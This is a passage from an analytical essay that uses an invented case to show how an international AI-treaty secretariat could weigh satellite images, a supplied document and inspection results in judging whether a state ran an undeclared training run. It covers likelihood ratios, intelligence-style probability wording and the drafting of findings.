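Multiplying the likelihood ratios of linked items as if the items were independent can also understate the evidence. In a DNA example in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025), multiplying the ratios for separate genetic markers gives 163, but the exact joint calculation gives 302. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) suggests treating correlated items as one joint piece of evidence. Here the secretariat would estimate how much more likely it was to receive both A's document and B's report if the alleged run took place than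 if it did not.

### The inspection

Inspectors enter C's site the next day. The power company's meters confirm 41 days at full load from 1 March. The site's job logs are complete for February and from 11 April onwards, but the inspectors find none for the days between. In February C's engineers joined all the halls into one fast network, which a site that answers customers' requests does not need.

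If C had hidden a run, inspectors might find evidence like this 40 per cent of the time, since a careful state would have left less. If C had not, they might find it 2 per cent of the time. The inspection therefore multiplies the odds of a hidden run by 20 and raises the probability to 96 per cent. Most of that increase comes from the missing logs and the new network, because the meter readings largely repeat what the images had already shown.

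The secretariat gives C a summary that names the site, the dates and the size of the alleged run. C denies the run. It says that customers used more computing in March, that a storage fault destroyed the logs and that A forged the document. The denial alone does not change the odds. The explanation about customers is more useful because C could support it with their bills, but C produces none.

### What the arithmetic is good for

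The council can repeat the calculation while leaving out evidence that it doubts or that C has not seen.

| Evidence the council counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Images, document and inspection | 480 to 19 | 96% |
| The same, if forgery is three times as probable | 160 to 19 | 89% |
| Images and inspection | 80 to 19 | 81% |
| Inspection alone | 20 to 19 | 51% |

Before the inspection, the argument about forgery lowered the probability from 56 per cent to 30, but afterwards it changes it by only seven points. The inspectors' evidence still does not settle the case on its own. C has seen the images and the inspection results but not the document, so a council that refuses to rely on undisclosed material must decide whether C's 81 per cent is enough.

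Every number here is illustrative, and a council may reasonably refuse to use any. Nobody has a record of past hidden runs from which to calculate the starting odds, and delegates could argue over each ratio for months. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from PHIA, the British office that sets standards for intelligence analysis, says that British analysts express probabilities in words because figures such as 55 per cent look too precise for judgements that mostly lack numerical data. The secretariat's staff could still do the sums privately, and they would see that the questions about forgery and B's source deserve more effort than, for example, buying another satellite image.

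### Drafting the finding

Whether or not the council uses numbers, its finding should keep the inspectors' evidence apart from what governments supplied. A draft might read:

1. Inspectors visited the site on 20 and 21 May. They found complete job logs for February and from 11 April onwards, and none for 1 March to 10 April. They also found a network joining all the halls, which C's engineers installed in February.
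2. The power company's meters recorded full load throughout the 41 days. Satellite images that the secretariat bought are consistent with this.
3. State A supplied a document that describes a training run of 3×10²⁶ operations on those dates. A forger could have taken the dates from the images. The secretariat does not know who held the document before A.
4. State B reported the same run. The secretariat believes that B relied on A's document and gave the report no separate weight.
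5. State A let the secretariat and the council's examiner read the document but withheld it from the other council members and from State C. C received a summary giving the site, the dates and the size of the run. A told nobody how it had obtained the document.
6. State C denies the run. It attributes the load to customers and the missing logs to a storage fault, and says that A forged the document. It has not produced customers' bills.
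7. The council's conclusion.

The first paragraph reports that inspectors found no logs, not that C deleted them. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, makes the same distinction. It treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, while "None of the material was present" may not be one.

The draft names A because A had to argue its case openly once it sought a finding. By contrast, the IAEA's 2011 annex on Iran mostly attributed supplied information to unnamed "Member States". One passage noted that two claims came from the same state, but readers could not track each supplier through the annex. A fixed label for each supplier, such as "State 1", would protect its identity and still let delegates count the sources.

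### Three ways to word the conclusion

| Model | Wording for the invented case |
|---|---|
| The IAEA in 2011 | "The secretariat finds the information on an undeclared training run to be, overall, credible." |
| Intelligence services | "State C almost certainly carried out an undeclared training run. The secretariat has moderate confidence in this judgement, because it does not know where a key document came from." |
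| Forensic science | "The evidence is about 480 times more probable if State C carried out an undeclared training run than if it did not." |

A divided council could agree most easily on "overall, credible", because the phrase commits nobody to a probability, and a delegate could read it as 56 per cent or 96. The word "credible" is also risky in an AI agreement. The MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions", including military strikes as a last resort, where there is "credible evidence" of forbidden work towards superintelligence. A state that wanted to bomb C's data centre could cite the secretariat's use of the same word.

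Intelligence services state likelihood more clearly. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for American intelligence analysts, assign each phrase a range. "Almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent, and "likely" means 55 to 80. Britain's ranges differ slightly, so an American analyst would call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely" and a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". An AI body would need to print its own table in every finding.

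Confidence ratings cause more trouble. In principle they describe how good the basis for a judgement is, and ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A paper written in 2019 at the National Intelligence University (2024), a college for American intelligence staff, reported that the 2007 version of the rules had not defined the levels and that agencies still used them differently. The 2002 American estimate on Iraq's weapons also gave confidence levels without explaining them. The invented wording doesn't explain its "moderate" rating either. Doubts about the document had already lowered the probability, so the rating may count them twice. A delegate could also ask how the secretariat can be almost certain of something in which it has only moderate confidence.

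Under the forensic wording, the experts report how strongly the evidence supports one account over another, and the council decides whether C broke the agreement. But delegates could easily take "480 times more probable" to mean that C is 480 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. The Forensic Science Regulator warns against this mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy. If only one site in 1,000 hid a run, the same evidence would give odds of 480 to 999 that C hid one, a probability of about 32 per cent. Researchers have not settled how best to explain such ratios, according to the review *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025).

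A council of diplomats should probably use a likelihood word with its range beside it, followed by plain reasons instead of a confidence rating. In the invented case, the conclusion would be: "State C almost certainly (95 to 99 per cent) carried out an undeclared training run. The council would have thought this very likely (80 to 95 per cent) without the document that State C has not seen." The secretariat could keep the ratios for its technical annex. A council that dislikes percentages could give the ranges only in a general table.

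### If C refuses access

Suppose instead that C turns the inspectors away. The secretariat has only the images and the document, which gave a 56 per cent probability of guilt. A guilty state might refuse 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 40 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect military customers, so the refusal doubles the odds of guilt and raises the probability to 72 per cent. If C also turned down a visit limited to the power meters and network cables, the secretariat might judge the two refusals together four times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one, which would bring the probability to 83 per cent.

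The council should still not find that C carried out the run. Without A's document the figure would be 46 per cent, so the finding would depend on material C had never seen. The council can make a narrower finding that needs no intelligence:

"State C did not admit inspectors within the 24 hours the agreement allows. The secretariat therefore cannot verify whether an undeclared training run took place at the site."

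The IAEA used similar language in 2011, when it wrote that it was "unable to provide credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" because Iran was not cooperating. This wording leaves open whether the state is guilty. The council should not add that a run "probably" occurred, because readers would remember only that.

The MIRI draft offers a remedy that does not require proof of a violation. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how a declared site uses its chips, the operator must switch them off, and the body must keep checking that they stay off. Satellites are much better at checking this than at detecting training, because a 100 MW site should be noticeably cooler after it shuts down. If C kept the chips running, other states could see the new breach themselves.

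### A checklist for a finding

Delegates and outside experts could use these questions to judge whether a council reached such a finding soundly. Some of the questions are adapted from the standards that ODNI and PHIA set for their own analysts.

1. Did the council name the exact breach, such as a hidden run or a refusal of access, and does the evidence support that breach?
2. Can a reader tell what inspectors saw, what governments supplied and what the secretariat assumed?
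3. How many original sources lie behind the supplied reports?
4. Did anyone other than the supplying state test the documents, and did the secretariat list the tests they failed or never underwent?
5. Did the secretariat look for innocent explanations, and did it decide beforehand what would change its mind?
6. Did the accused state know enough to answer before the vote, and did the council report its actual arguments?
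7. Did the council record what the supplying state withheld, and from whom?
8. Would the conclusion stand without the material that the accused state has not seen?
9. Do the words for likelihood have published meanings?
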